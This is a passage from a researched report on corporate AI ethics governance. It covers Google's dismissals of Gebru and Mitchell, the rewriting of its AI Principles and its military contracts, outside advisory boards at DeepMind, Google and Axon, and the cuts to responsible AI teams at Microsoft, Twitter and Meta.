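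Both accounts agree that Google ordered the withdrawal, that Gebru said she might leave, and that Google ended her employment sooner than she had proposed. Whether she resigned is partly a legal question. The evidence on Dean's scientific objection is clearer. The draft had 128 references and mentioned research on smaller and less biased models, though it argued that such work had not gone far enough. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that internal reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive information and "never for the quality of the literature review". A company may decide not to put its name to a paper, but Google applied an unusual test to this one, which criticized a technology the company was about to depend on.

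Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she didn't think her dismissal was "just about this paper", and described two years of conflict over the treatment of women and Black employees. She also said that senior staff at Google Cloud had respected her team and often asked for its help. By December 15, more than 2,600 Google employees had signed a petition against her dismissal.

### Mitchell's dismissal and the reorganization

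Mitchell lost access to her email in January 2021. Tech Brew's *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) reports that she had used a script to search her messages for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. Google was investigating her for allegedly copying documents about Gebru's departure to a personal computer. These may be descriptions of the same act, which Google treated as a security breach and her supporters saw as an attempt to expose wrongdoing.

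On February 18 Google put Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, in charge of a new center for responsible AI. *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team* reported that the center would oversee the Ethical AI team and coordinate ten teams' work on fairness and bias. On February 19 Google dismissed Mitchell, and Dean apologized to employees for how the company had handled Gebru's exit.

Google wrote in its 2021 update that the combined group was "growing to 200 experts", but it had formed the group by merging dozens of existing teams, so the figure does not measure new hiring. Tech Brew (2022) asked about Google's promise to double its AI ethics staff a year after the company made it, and got few details. Google also said it had made its review of research papers more consistent and transparent, but declined to tell Tech Brew whether it had changed anything. Alex Hanna, who had left the Ethical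 AI team, called the process "arbitrary" and said the outcome depended on who reviewed the paper.

Google continued to publish research on responsible innovation, with more than 500 papers between 2018 and 2021 by its own count. Its list for 2021 included one on the environmental impact of large models, a subject of the disputed paper. Outsiders can't tell from this count which papers Google's reviewers softened or held back, and Gebru said this had happened to her team before.

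### The split of January 2024

The Responsible Innovation team avoided this kind of public conflict. In 2022 Google moved the team into its compliance office and called the move a sign of maturity. In January 2024 Gennai left her post as the team's leader, and Google divided the team. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reported that 90% of the staff went to trust and safety, which handles abuse of Google's products. The team had 30 people, so about three stayed in the compliance office.

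A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. A few months later, Google explained in *Building for our AI future* that it was investing more in AI testing within trust and safety, and moving the responsible AI researchers, whom Croak had led, to Google DeepMind to put them closer to the people building the models.

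This argument has some merit. A reviewer who joins a project early can change its design, while one who arrives just before launch can usually only ask for a filter. Trust and safety also had more staff and existing authority over products. But trust and safety staff mainly ask whether people will misuse a product, while Gennai's team could also ask whether Google should build it at all. Employees scattered through a large department may find it harder to press that question than a small team with its own leader. Google has not released a comparison of reviews or refusals before and after the split that would settle the matter.

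Google absorbed most of the team into two other departments and did not abandon the work. It still publishes an annual report on its principles. The heads of responsibility at those two departments signed the latest one, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026).

### The 2018 and 2025 texts compared

Google wrote in its 2023 update that the list of forbidden applications "may evolve", a line absent from the original announcement. On February 4, 2025, it replaced all seven aims and the list with three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The table compares the original clauses with the current ones in Google's *Our AI Principles*.

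| 2018 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits must substantially exceed foreseeable risks | Likely benefits should substantially outweigh foreseeable risks | Kept |
| Avoid unfair bias, especially over race, gender, income, belief and similar traits | "Avoid unfair bias" | Shortened; the list of traits is gone |
| Build and test for safety | Rigorous design, testing, monitoring and safeguards | Kept; research on security added |
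| Feedback, explanations, appeal and human control | Human oversight, due diligence and feedback | Weakened; explanations and appeal are gone |
| Privacy through notice, consent and control over data | Promote privacy and security | Weakened; respect for intellectual property added |
| High scientific standards | Scientific method and open inquiry | Kept |
| Limit harmful uses | Make tools that help others innovate | Replaced |
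| No technology likely to cause overall harm | The general test of benefits and risks | Merged into that test |
| No weapons | Nothing | Removed |
| No surveillance that violates accepted norms | Nothing | Removed |
| No technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Oversight to align with user goals, social responsibility, and principles of law and human rights | Changed from a ban to an aim |

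Much of the everyday review work could continue under the new text, and a committee could still reject a biased credit product. The largest change is in what employees and journalists can hold the company to. In 2018 they could ask whether a product was a weapon, but now they have to ask whether its benefits substantially outweigh its risks, which Google itself judges. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* called the remaining reference to human rights "almost meaningless". That slightly overstates the case, since the reference still gives reviewers grounds to object, though they now have to balance it against the customer's goals.

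James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the revision in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a research topic into a technology that billions of people use, and that governments and standards bodies had published frameworks companies could follow. They also described a global competition for AI leadership, said that democracies should lead AI development, and called on companies and governments with shared values to build AI that "supports national security."

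Only the last reason has much to do with weapons. A technology's spread is a reason to update the rules, but it doesn't explain why Google should drop a ban on one use. Outside frameworks could replace Google's list if they contained similar bans, but the American framework that Manyika and Hassabis cited is a guide to managing risk and leaves each company to decide what to refuse. The two men did not mention weapons or the list's removal in the post.

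### Military work and the protests of 2026

Google had sold technology to a military customer while the promise was still in force. In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Breese (2026) reported in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that the companies agreed not to shut down the service or deny it to particular government bodies. Leaked training materials showed that Israeli departments, including the Ministry of Defense, could use Google's tools to detect faces and track objects.

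Google has said the contract is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. That may accurately describe its purpose, and detecting a face in a picture is different from identifying the person, a capability Google had declined to sell as a general service. But the terms Breese described would have made the principles hard to enforce, because Google would have given up its most obvious remedy, cutting off a ministry that used the tools for surveillance that broke accepted norms.

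The April 2026 contract went further by opening Gemini to the Pentagon for any lawful purpose. Breese reported that the permitted uses could include planning missions and targeting weapons. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) noted that on May 1 the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements for its classified networks.

Under the agreement, the models are not for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Both limits are narrower than the 2018 promises, which covered surveillance in any country and weapons of every kind. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in October, doubted that Google could enforce even these limits. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's report, says he told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto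 how the Pentagon used its AI and to know little about that use. Google replied that it reviews public sector contracts through a consistent process that includes its AI Principles.

After the employees' letter failed, some opponents left. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director resigned in June. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned in October. Her team looked for beneficial uses of AI, and she had worked on using it to route electricity more efficiently. She told Breese she had come to think of her job as "building the nice face of the devil". When she asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, a senior manager refused. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quoted her resignation letter, in which she wrote that she no longer believed the technology would have "a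 net positive impact on society."

Liguori, who had spoken to reporters despite a lifelong agreement not to criticize Google, won one concession. In November an executive told British staff that the company would not enforce such agreements against people who had left. Former employees in Britain can therefore speak more freely about the military contracts, which remain in place.

### What the promise prevented

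Google had already decided to let the Maven contract expire when it published the principles on June 7, 2018, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). The weapons clause therefore did not cause that decision, though it gets credit for it. The military work that the clause most likely did prevent was a Pentagon contract that Google stopped bidding for that October, and the company gave the principles as only part of its reason.

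Google's clearest refusals were of credit scoring and emotion-reading software, neither of which involved weapons. Google based these refusals on its aims on bias and social benefit, which many people had expected to be the vaguer part of the document. Those aims worked because a committee met regularly, could reject deals, and considered cases in which Google risked losing only one customer or one feature. Nimbus and the Pentagon agreement involved governments and much larger strategic interests, and no one has shown that a review committee hindered either.

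It is also uncertain whether the old clause would have blocked the 2026 agreement. Google could have argued that Gemini's main purpose is not to injure anyone. Its opponents could have answered that the clause also covered a technology's "implementation", and that choosing targets directly facilitates injury. They would have had a strong case, and Google would have had to answer it in public or change the wording first. Google changed the wording 14 months before the agreement, so the promise was no longer in place by then, though the timing doesn't prove that Google had this deal in mind.

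The clause could limit only what Google contributed, and Google could delete it without anyone's permission. If Google had refused to sign, the Pentagon might not have lost much, because seven other companies were willing to. For almost seven years, though, employees could quote the clause to their managers, and managers could cite it to turn down work they were not eager to do.

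## Outside advisers at DeepMind, Google, Axon and the Partnership on AI

Google's reviewers worked for Google, and the company could rewrite the principles they applied. Some companies also sought outside oversight. Google promised DeepMind an ethics board when it bought the lab in 2014, and DeepMind appointed a panel to review its health work in 2016. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an ethics board in 2018. Google announced an advisory council in 2019.

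The health panel, Axon's board and Google's council could all advise, but none could block a product. The table compares their other terms.

| Body | Who chose the members | What they could see | Pay | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's health panel, 2016 | A DeepMind co-founder | Almost everything, with no secrecy agreement | None at first; £6,157 a year agreed by 2018 | DeepMind scrapped it after moving the health team to Google |
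| Axon's ethics board, 2018 | Axon, later with the board's help | Products in development, under a limited secrecy agreement | Up to $15,000 a year | Nine of 12 members resigned in 2022, and Axon replaced the board |
| Google's advisory council, 2019 | Google | Nothing, because it never met | Not announced | Google ended it after nine days |

### DeepMind's secret board and its public research unit

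DeepMind's ethics board can't be compared in this way because the company kept the board's work secret, so the public couldn't tell whether it changed any of DeepMind's plans. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017) cited a report in The Guardian that the board had convened in early 2016. In October 2017 outsiders still did not know who its members were or what they discussed. Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch argued that DeepMind should name them or at least explain why it wouldn't.

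That month DeepMind launched a separate research unit, Ethics & Society, under Verity Harding, who had worked on public policy for Google, and Sean Legassick, a technology consultant. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017), they said it was meant to help engineers apply ethics in their work and to help the public prepare for and influence the effects of AI. The unit would do its own research and fund work elsewhere.

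DeepMind's ethics unit started with eight employees. SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google’s DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) reported that DeepMind wanted to triple that number within a year and expected the first research papers in 2018. AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (2017) put the target at about 25 people. Both figures are hiring targets, not the size the unit reached.

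The company's review of the year, *2017* (DeepMind, 2017), lists five of the outside fellows who advised the unit: the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the climate specialist Christiana Figueres, the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs, and James Manyika, then at the McKinsey Global Institute. Manyika later became a Google executive and helped explain why Google had rewritten its AI Principles.

The fellows' job was to guide the unit's research, not to review DeepMind's products. A fellow could suggest a study of bias in medical software, for example, without having any say over whether DeepMind supplied such software to a hospital. In *Artificial intelligence, ethics and public confidence*, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, said it expected the unit to be an important source of knowledge but argued that a team inside DeepMind could not have the independence needed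 for public trust.

That objection is stronger against the unit's role as a watchdog than against its research, since readers can check a published argument no matter who paid for it. But an employer can try to stop a paper before outsiders read it, as Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru showed three years later.

### The panel that reviewed DeepMind's health work

DeepMind gave the reviewers of its health business much more freedom. DeepMind Health worked with hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Its main product was Streams, a phone app that showed test results to doctors and nurses and warned them about acute kidney injury, which is sudden kidney damage that often has no early symptoms. Streams used a standard NHS formula and no AI, but DeepMind was testing machine learning on eye scans, mammograms and radiotherapy planning.

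Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, personally chose the nine members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel. He wanted critics with a reputation for integrity, and wrote, "We need people like that, to yell at us." According to the panel's first annual report (2017), members signed no secrecy agreements and could speak to the press whenever they wished. They elected their own chair, the former member of Parliament Julian Huppert, and set their own agenda. DeepMind required only that they publish a report every year.

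DeepMind also gave the panel £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, whom the members could hire without DeepMind's approval. The panel spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind agreed to raise the budget. The money paid for security tests, a legal opinion and a study of how easily hospital staff could use Streams. This let the panel check some of DeepMind's claims independently, which unpaid advisers with full-time jobs could not easily have done without outside help.

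Its most serious subject was the Royal Free, a London hospital group that had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients without their consent. The panel's lawyer concluded that the hospital was responsible for the data and that DeepMind had processed it on the hospital's behalf. In July 2017 Britain's data protection regulator agreed on those roles and ruled that the hospital had broken the law. DeepMind admitted it had underestimated the rules on patient data and people's fears about a technology company working in health.

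DeepMind announced the panel together with its health business in February 2016, 17 months before the ruling, but Research Professional News later described the panel as a response to concerns about this data.

The panel's second report shows what DeepMind did about its advice. The table gives five examples from the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018).

| Issue raised in 2017 | Position in June 2018 |
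|---|---|
| Minor security weaknesses | DeepMind had dealt with them, and the panel saw no need for another audit |
| No warning when the app lost its connection | DeepMind had added one |
| Future public contracts should be open | DeepMind had published new hospital contracts, with redactions |
| Too little work with the public | DeepMind had held public events and built a group of more than 50 patients and carers, but still explained its ties to Google poorly |
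| Streams might not suit ordinary hospitals | DeepMind was adapting the app to each site, but the panel wanted it to work with hospitals less used to new technology |

DeepMind could make most of these changes without giving up much, but they were specific, and the panel checked them a year later. Few of the company programs covered so far have a public record of outsiders criticizing them and then returning to inspect them again.

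DeepMind had told the public that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services". In its 2018 report, the panel pointed out that the mammogram project already used Google's cloud, and asked DeepMind to explain exactly what it meant. The panel also asked whether a new chief executive, or Google's parent company Alphabet, could reverse commitments that went beyond what the law required, and recommended that DeepMind find a way to prevent this.

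Dominic King, the former surgeon who led the Streams team, welcomed the panel's "robust challenges" in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018). Five months later, on November 13, DeepMind announced that his team would join Google. In *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018), the company's leaders promised that hospitals would keep control of their patients' data but did not mention the panel. DeepMind confirmed in September 2019 that the transfer had taken place.

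DeepMind said it would scrap the panel in its existing form because it was too focused on Britain and "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*. The members had studied British hospitals and British law, but they had also written that their 12 principles for health technology companies should apply worldwide. DeepMind could have kept the panel and added members from other countries.

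In April 2019, Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* cited a Wall Street Journal report that the panel's members had questioned their access to information, the power of their recommendations and DeepMind's independence from Google. Yet in their first annual report, they had praised their "almost unfettered access". Access may have worsened later, or some members may have been less satisfied than the joint report suggested.

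### Google's nine-day council

By then Google had closed another group of advisers. On March 26, 2019, Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which would consider hard cases under the company's AI Principles. His announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019), named eight members, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former diplomat William Burns, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of its discussions.

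Google also released a document about the council with a short biography of each member (Google, 2019). It contained no rules on what the members could see or how the company would respond to their advice, so readers could judge the council only by its membership.

According to Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*, one person declined the invitation within a week. On April 1 a group of Google employees published a letter calling for James's removal and describing her as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", as Kowitt (2019) reported in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's copy, *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019), attributes the letter to 2,476 employees. On April 4 Walker added a note to his announcement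 saying that the council could not function as Google had wanted and that the company was ending it.

Bryson believed that everyone would be less safe without the council, including the people its opponents wanted to protect. She wrote in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019) that the council was due to spend its first meeting testing Google's draft policy on face recognition. That would have taken a full day, at least a quarter of the time Google wanted from the members. Google employees had told her they were deeply worried about the technology.

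She also wrote that it was "never meant to be executive control". The members would have worked about four days a year, and Google could have ignored their advice. Even so, they might have found a serious flaw in a draft policy. Bryson's larger claim about safety can't be tested because the council never gave Google any advice.

Bryson said that Google had looked for outspoken people with different views who would still listen to each other. Google employees objected that a seat on the council gave James influence and implied that the company considered her views acceptable. Google made the conflict harder to resolve by announcing the full list of members before the council had any work to show. Even Bryson learned the other members' names late, and she didn't look them up until just before the announcement became controversial.

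Walker promised to find other ways to get outside opinions. Google later consulted outsiders on particular questions, including surveillance, on which it worked with Business for Social Responsibility in 2022. This kind of consultation lets a company choose both the adviser and the question, and avoids a dispute over who deserves a permanent seat.

### How Axon's board won a limit on face recognition

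Axon's board also faced opposition at the start. In April 2018 more than 40 civil rights and community groups told the board in a letter that live face recognition on police body cameras was categorically unethical. They warned that an officer might use force against an innocent person the software had misidentified. They also wanted the board to give a central role to people from heavily policed communities. Axon had invited civil liberties and racial justice advocates to join, but most had declined, some partly because of the secrecy agreement.

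The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes how the board's members were chosen and paid. The board then had eleven members, including lawyers, technologists and people with police experience. Axon had chosen the first members, and the board had suggested and approved later ones. Each member could receive $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a center at New York University's law school that ran the board's meetings and helped write its reports. The center's director, Barry Friedman, was on the board.

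These payments gave the advisers a reason to stay on good terms with Axon, although most of them later resigned and gave up the money. The secrecy agreement probably did more to limit what the public could learn. Members could discuss a technology once Axon had made it public, but not products the company abandoned, so outsiders would normally never hear about an idea that the board had talked Axon out of early.

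In return, Axon made written commitments to the board. The most important was to consult the members before launching any new product that raised ethical concerns. Axon also agreed to explain its algorithms and the data behind them, and to let employees with concerns contact a board member outside the company. At first Axon took these duties so seriously that its presentations took up much of the meetings. To save meeting time, it began sending short videos in advance.

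The board judged a technology by its specific uses. Members described a use, then its benefits and drawbacks, and then considered how to design the product. They could stop before the design step if they found no meaningful benefit. For example, face recognition might spare a driver without a license a trip to the police station, but the members didn't know how often police took people in just to identify them. The software could also find people with open arrest warrants, but most warrants were for minor offenses.

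The board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify using it on body cameras. It would at least have to become far more accurate and work equally well for people of different races and genders. The board also wanted each community to debate and approve the technology before its police used it. It asked Axon to commit publicly not to develop face matching, which identifies a person by comparing their face with those in a database.

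Axon agreed. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, said the company would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", according to Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*. Axon gave up little by promising this in 2019. It had told the board that nobody was working on putting face matching into a product, and a camera's battery could not have supported continuous scanning for a whole shift. But Axon was the largest American maker of body cameras, so its decision kept the feature from many police forces that might have wanted it.

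The limit lasted almost six and a half years, until police in Edmonton, Canada, gave face recognition cameras to up to 50 officers in December 2025. The force said in its announcement, *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (Edmonton Police Service, 2025), that it was the first in the world to test Axon's version. Smith called the trial "early-stage field research", not a product launch, according to an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald. Friedman replied that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert review. Smith's wording in 2019 had left the company free to do this even if the board's conditions remained unmet.

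In the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022), members said their advice had also led Axon to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media, support laws on license plate readers, and set up a group of community advisers. Members had a reason to emphasize their influence, but they named specific decisions that Axon could have disputed.

### The resignations over armed drones

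The board spent more than a year considering a drone armed with a Taser. Axon first proposed a small trial in which police would use the drone only when it might prevent an officer from firing a gun. In the spring of 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the trial. The members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the safeguards they would want.

In late May a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2, without consulting the board, Smith announced a much broader plan to put the drones in schools and other public places in advance, with cameras and AI to detect an attack. The members had never considered this use. Friedman told The Markup, a news site, that he had "begged" Smith not to announce it before talking to the board (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, The Markup, 2023).

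Nine of the twelve members resigned on June 6. Only eight had voted against the earlier trial, so at least one of the nine must have been willing to let Axon test an armed drone under strict conditions. The nine objected that the new plan involved constant surveillance, which they had opposed for years, and that Axon had not consulted them as promised. They also did not believe the drones could realistically stop mass shootings.

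Smith announced a pause the same day, Fronteras Desk reported in *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. But in April 2023 Axon wrote that it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. In September Axon told The Markup that it had no armed drone for sale and was still in the early stages. The resignations clearly interrupted the announced plan, but it is less certain that they delayed a finished product, since Axon may not have been close to having one.

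Axon replaced the board in September 2022 with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders, who consider a limited number of products each year. Axon calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it. The Markup found neither public reports nor the council's operating rules on Axon's website, and Axon would not make members available for interviews. The council may give good advice in private, but outsiders have much less evidence about its work than they had about the old board's.

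### The Partnership on AI and separate legal form

Unlike the company panels, the Partnership on AI was a separate nonprofit. Technology companies founded it in 2016 to bring competitors together with universities and campaign groups. In 2017 DeepMind co-chaired the partnership, which added 43 members and hired Terah Lyons as executive director. The members planned to study bias in algorithms and the effects of automation on jobs, among other subjects.

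A single company can't end an organization like this as easily as Google closed its own council, by adding a note to a blog post. The organization can also draw on several companies' experience when it writes guidance. However, competitors have good reasons not to show each other unreleased products. Axon's advisers could question engineers about a particular camera before it went on sale, which would be difficult with the engineers' rivals in the room.

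Separate legal status does not protect a body from its owner, either. DeepMind was a legally separate company within Alphabet when Google took over its health team, but the review panel still lost its role. To keep it, the panel would have needed a right that Alphabet could not remove, such as a contract with the hospitals that required independent review. OpenAI's nonprofit board, by contrast, had legal authority over the company.

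### Published reports and public resignations

Published reports gave DeepMind's health panel and Axon's board more influence than their formal powers would suggest. DeepMind had to answer specific criticisms and knew that the panel would return to them the following year. Axon's board asked for a public reply to its first report, and the company's promise on face recognition followed. DeepMind's ethics board may have given equally good advice, but without a published report, outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had taken it.

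Reports are also more useful if someone outside the company keeps a copy. When The Markup looked for the recommendations and reports of Axon's old board in 2023, they were gone from the company's website. The Policing Project still lists the main reports and their dates on its page *Axon AI Ethics Board*, so Axon's customers and critics can compare the Edmonton trial with the conditions the board set in 2019.

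The threat of resigning in public can restrain a company when the advisers are well known and the company has made them a clear promise. Both conditions applied to Axon in June 2022, and it paused its drone plan within hours. The departures also gave shareholders an argument against the drones. The Jubitz Family Foundation, which promotes nonviolence, cited Axon's failure to consult its advisers when it asked other shareholders to vote against further development.

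But advisers can carry out this threat only once. After the nine left, they could no longer question Axon's engineers or see its early designs, and Axon chose their replacements. Without that access, they tried to persuade the public and lawmakers instead. Their report on the drones, published in January 2023, recommended that only a human should decide to fire and that local lawmakers should approve any use.

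Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop". Events after DeepMind's health team moved to Google support this view. DeepMind could drop the panel because it had created the panel voluntarily, but the data protection regulator said it expected the measures from its audits to stay in place.

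## The responsible AI teams cut at Microsoft, Twitter and Meta

A company can reassign or lay off its own employees, which gives it more control over them than over outside advisers. Between September 2022 and the end of 2023, Microsoft, Twitter and Facebook's parent company, Meta, closed or broke up four responsible AI teams.

| Team | Start | Largest known size | End | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
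| Microsoft: Ethics and Society | By 2020 | About 30 | Cut to about seven in October 2022, closed in March 2023 | Specialists work better inside product teams |
| Twitter: Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability | Prominent from 2020 | Not established | November 2022 | No comment |
| Meta: Responsible Innovation | Not established | About two dozen | September 2022 | Staff now work directly with product teams |
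| Meta: Responsible AI | 2018, as the Society and AI Lab | Not established | Dispersed from 2022, broken up in 2023 | Closer work with product designers |

### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Ethics and Society was one of several responsible AI groups at Microsoft. The Office of Responsible AI, founded in 2019, writes the company's rules and reviews its most sensitive projects. Ethics and Society worked with the people who designed the products. A former member told Platformer that product teams would read the Office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." Ethics and Society showed them how to apply the principles and wrote rules where there were none.

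In 2020 the team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. They created Judgment Call, a role-playing game that helps designers imagine the harms a product could cause and discuss them during development. It was part of a toolkit the team posted publicly. Later the team focused on the risks of putting OpenAI's models into Microsoft's products.

In October 2022 a reorganization left about seven people on Microsoft's ethics and society team. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, explained the decision in a meeting, and Platformer obtained a recording. He said the pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly was "very very high", so much of the team would move to other parts of the company. When one employee asked him to reconsider because of the harm Microsoft's products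 had done to society, he replied, "I don't think I will." He also told the staff that the team was "evolving" and would not disappear.

The remaining employees found they were too few to carry out their plans. On March 6, 2023, they learned on a video call with Montgomery that Microsoft was eliminating the team. Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns* dates the closure to January, the month of Microsoft's 10,000 layoffs, but Platformer's account of the call is more specific.

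The recording is better evidence than a later press statement because it captures what an executive told his staff at the time. Montgomery described pressure to release products, but he did not say that Scott or Nadella had ordered him to cut the ethics team. Microsoft had a lot of money at stake, having invested $11 billion in OpenAI and told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

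### The memo on Bing Image Creator

In 2022 the team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E to make pictures from written descriptions. In tests, a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The team warned that artists' complaints could damage Microsoft's brand. It also questioned OpenAI's decision to give users full ownership of the images and doubted that many artists had agreed to let companies train AI on their work.

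The team suggested several remedies, such as blocking prompts that named living artists or creating a marketplace that offered an artist's real work to anyone who searched for their name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a handful of countries that October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before the launch to address concerns in the memo, and that the memo had prompted more work by its responsible AI staff.

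Both accounts could be true, since Microsoft may have made smaller changes than the team wanted. The company did not tell Platformer what it had changed, so outsiders can't judge whether the changes dealt with the main problem. The team had also argued largely on commercial grounds, stressing the danger to the brand. That may have been the best way to persuade managers, but it encouraged them to weigh the anger of a few artists against the chance to get ahead of Google.

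Microsoft later addressed part of the wider problem. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), the company began consulting publishers and other creators in early 2023. After news publishers objected to their work being used to train AI, it then gave website owners more control over how Bing used their content. These controls don't stop anyone from imitating a living painter, which was the problem the team had found in its tests.

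### Microsoft's reply and its headcounts

Microsoft told Platformer that over six years it had increased the number of people accountable for its AI principles, both in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. In May 2023, Microsoft reported in *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. For the others, it was a core part of a job in a field such as engineering, research or sales. The final closure had affected seven people, equal to about 5% of the remaining full-time staff.

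By the end of 2023 the total had passed 400 people, and Microsoft reported that more than half worked on responsible AI full time. The full-time group had therefore grown from 129 to over 200 in about a year. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) noted that the added members included both existing employees and new hires. The increase therefore doesn't show how much new money Microsoft spent, though a reassigned engineer can be as useful as a new one.

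*Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, estimated that at most 4% of Microsoft's AI workforce was working on responsible AI. It assumed that the 400 people were equal to about 300 full-time jobs and compared that with an outside estimate of 7,133 AI employees. The result is rough, since the 400 include people in sales and policy who might not appear in a count of AI employees. Nobody has established what percentage would be enough.

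Microsoft's reply is therefore accurate about the numbers, but it is less convincing as an answer to the former employees, who worried about losing a particular kind of help. Some of that help now comes from "Responsible AI Champions", employees in each division who advise colleagues on applying the company's rules. Microsoft had more than 140 of them at the end of 2023, over 50 of whom had joined that year. Their duties overlap with the old team's, but they are spread across a huge company and many have other work to do.

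### Twitter's study of its own photo cropping

Twitter's ethics team did more of its work in public. It grew out of the company's research group and began working alongside product teams in 2020, according to TechPoint. Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in algorithmic ethics, led it and launched a competition that paid outsiders to find bias in one of Twitter's algorithms.

In the fall of 2020, users complained that Twitter's photo previews favored white faces over Black ones and sometimes focused on women's bodies. The software predicted which point in a picture people were most likely to look at, then cropped the picture around it. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra tested the complaints in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), using photographs of celebrities. They placed pictures of people from two groups side by side and recorded which person the software chose, repeating this 10,000 times for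 each pairing of Black women, Black men, white women and white men.

Without bias, the software would have chosen each group about half the time. It chose women more often than men and, by a smaller margin, white people more often than Black people. It chose a white woman over a Black man 63.5% of the time. When the researchers scored each photograph separately, the software favored Black men over white men. They suspected that lighter skin stood out more against the dark backgrounds common in the joined pictures, but had not proved it.

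The researchers found much less support for the complaint about women's bodies. In a sample of 100 pictures of each sex, the software centered the crop somewhere other than the head at most three times, usually because of something like the number on an athlete's shirt. They called for a larger check because this one was small.

They also explained how a slight preference could have a large effect. If the software gives one face a score of 51 and another a score of 49, it will choose the first face every time. If thousands of people share the picture, they will all see the same crop. The researchers called this "argmax bias", after the mathematical term for picking the option with the highest score.

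Treating every group equally would have solved only part of the problem, because the software, rather than the user, would still have chosen which people in a photograph to focus on. Yee and colleagues therefore recommended that Twitter drop this kind of cropping and give users more control. They published their code so other researchers could repeat the tests. Unlike Google in its dispute with Timnit Gebru a few months earlier, Twitter let its employees publish measurements of a fault in its own product.

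### Which politicians Twitter's algorithm promoted

When Twitter began using machine learning to rank posts in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. To study political bias, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. It measured how many people in each group saw posts from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020.

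An amplification of 0% means that a politician or party had the same reach in both feeds, and 100% means that the ranked feed gave them twice the reach. In Canada, amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In Britain, it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The main party of the right had a statistically significant advantage in all of the seven countries except Germany.

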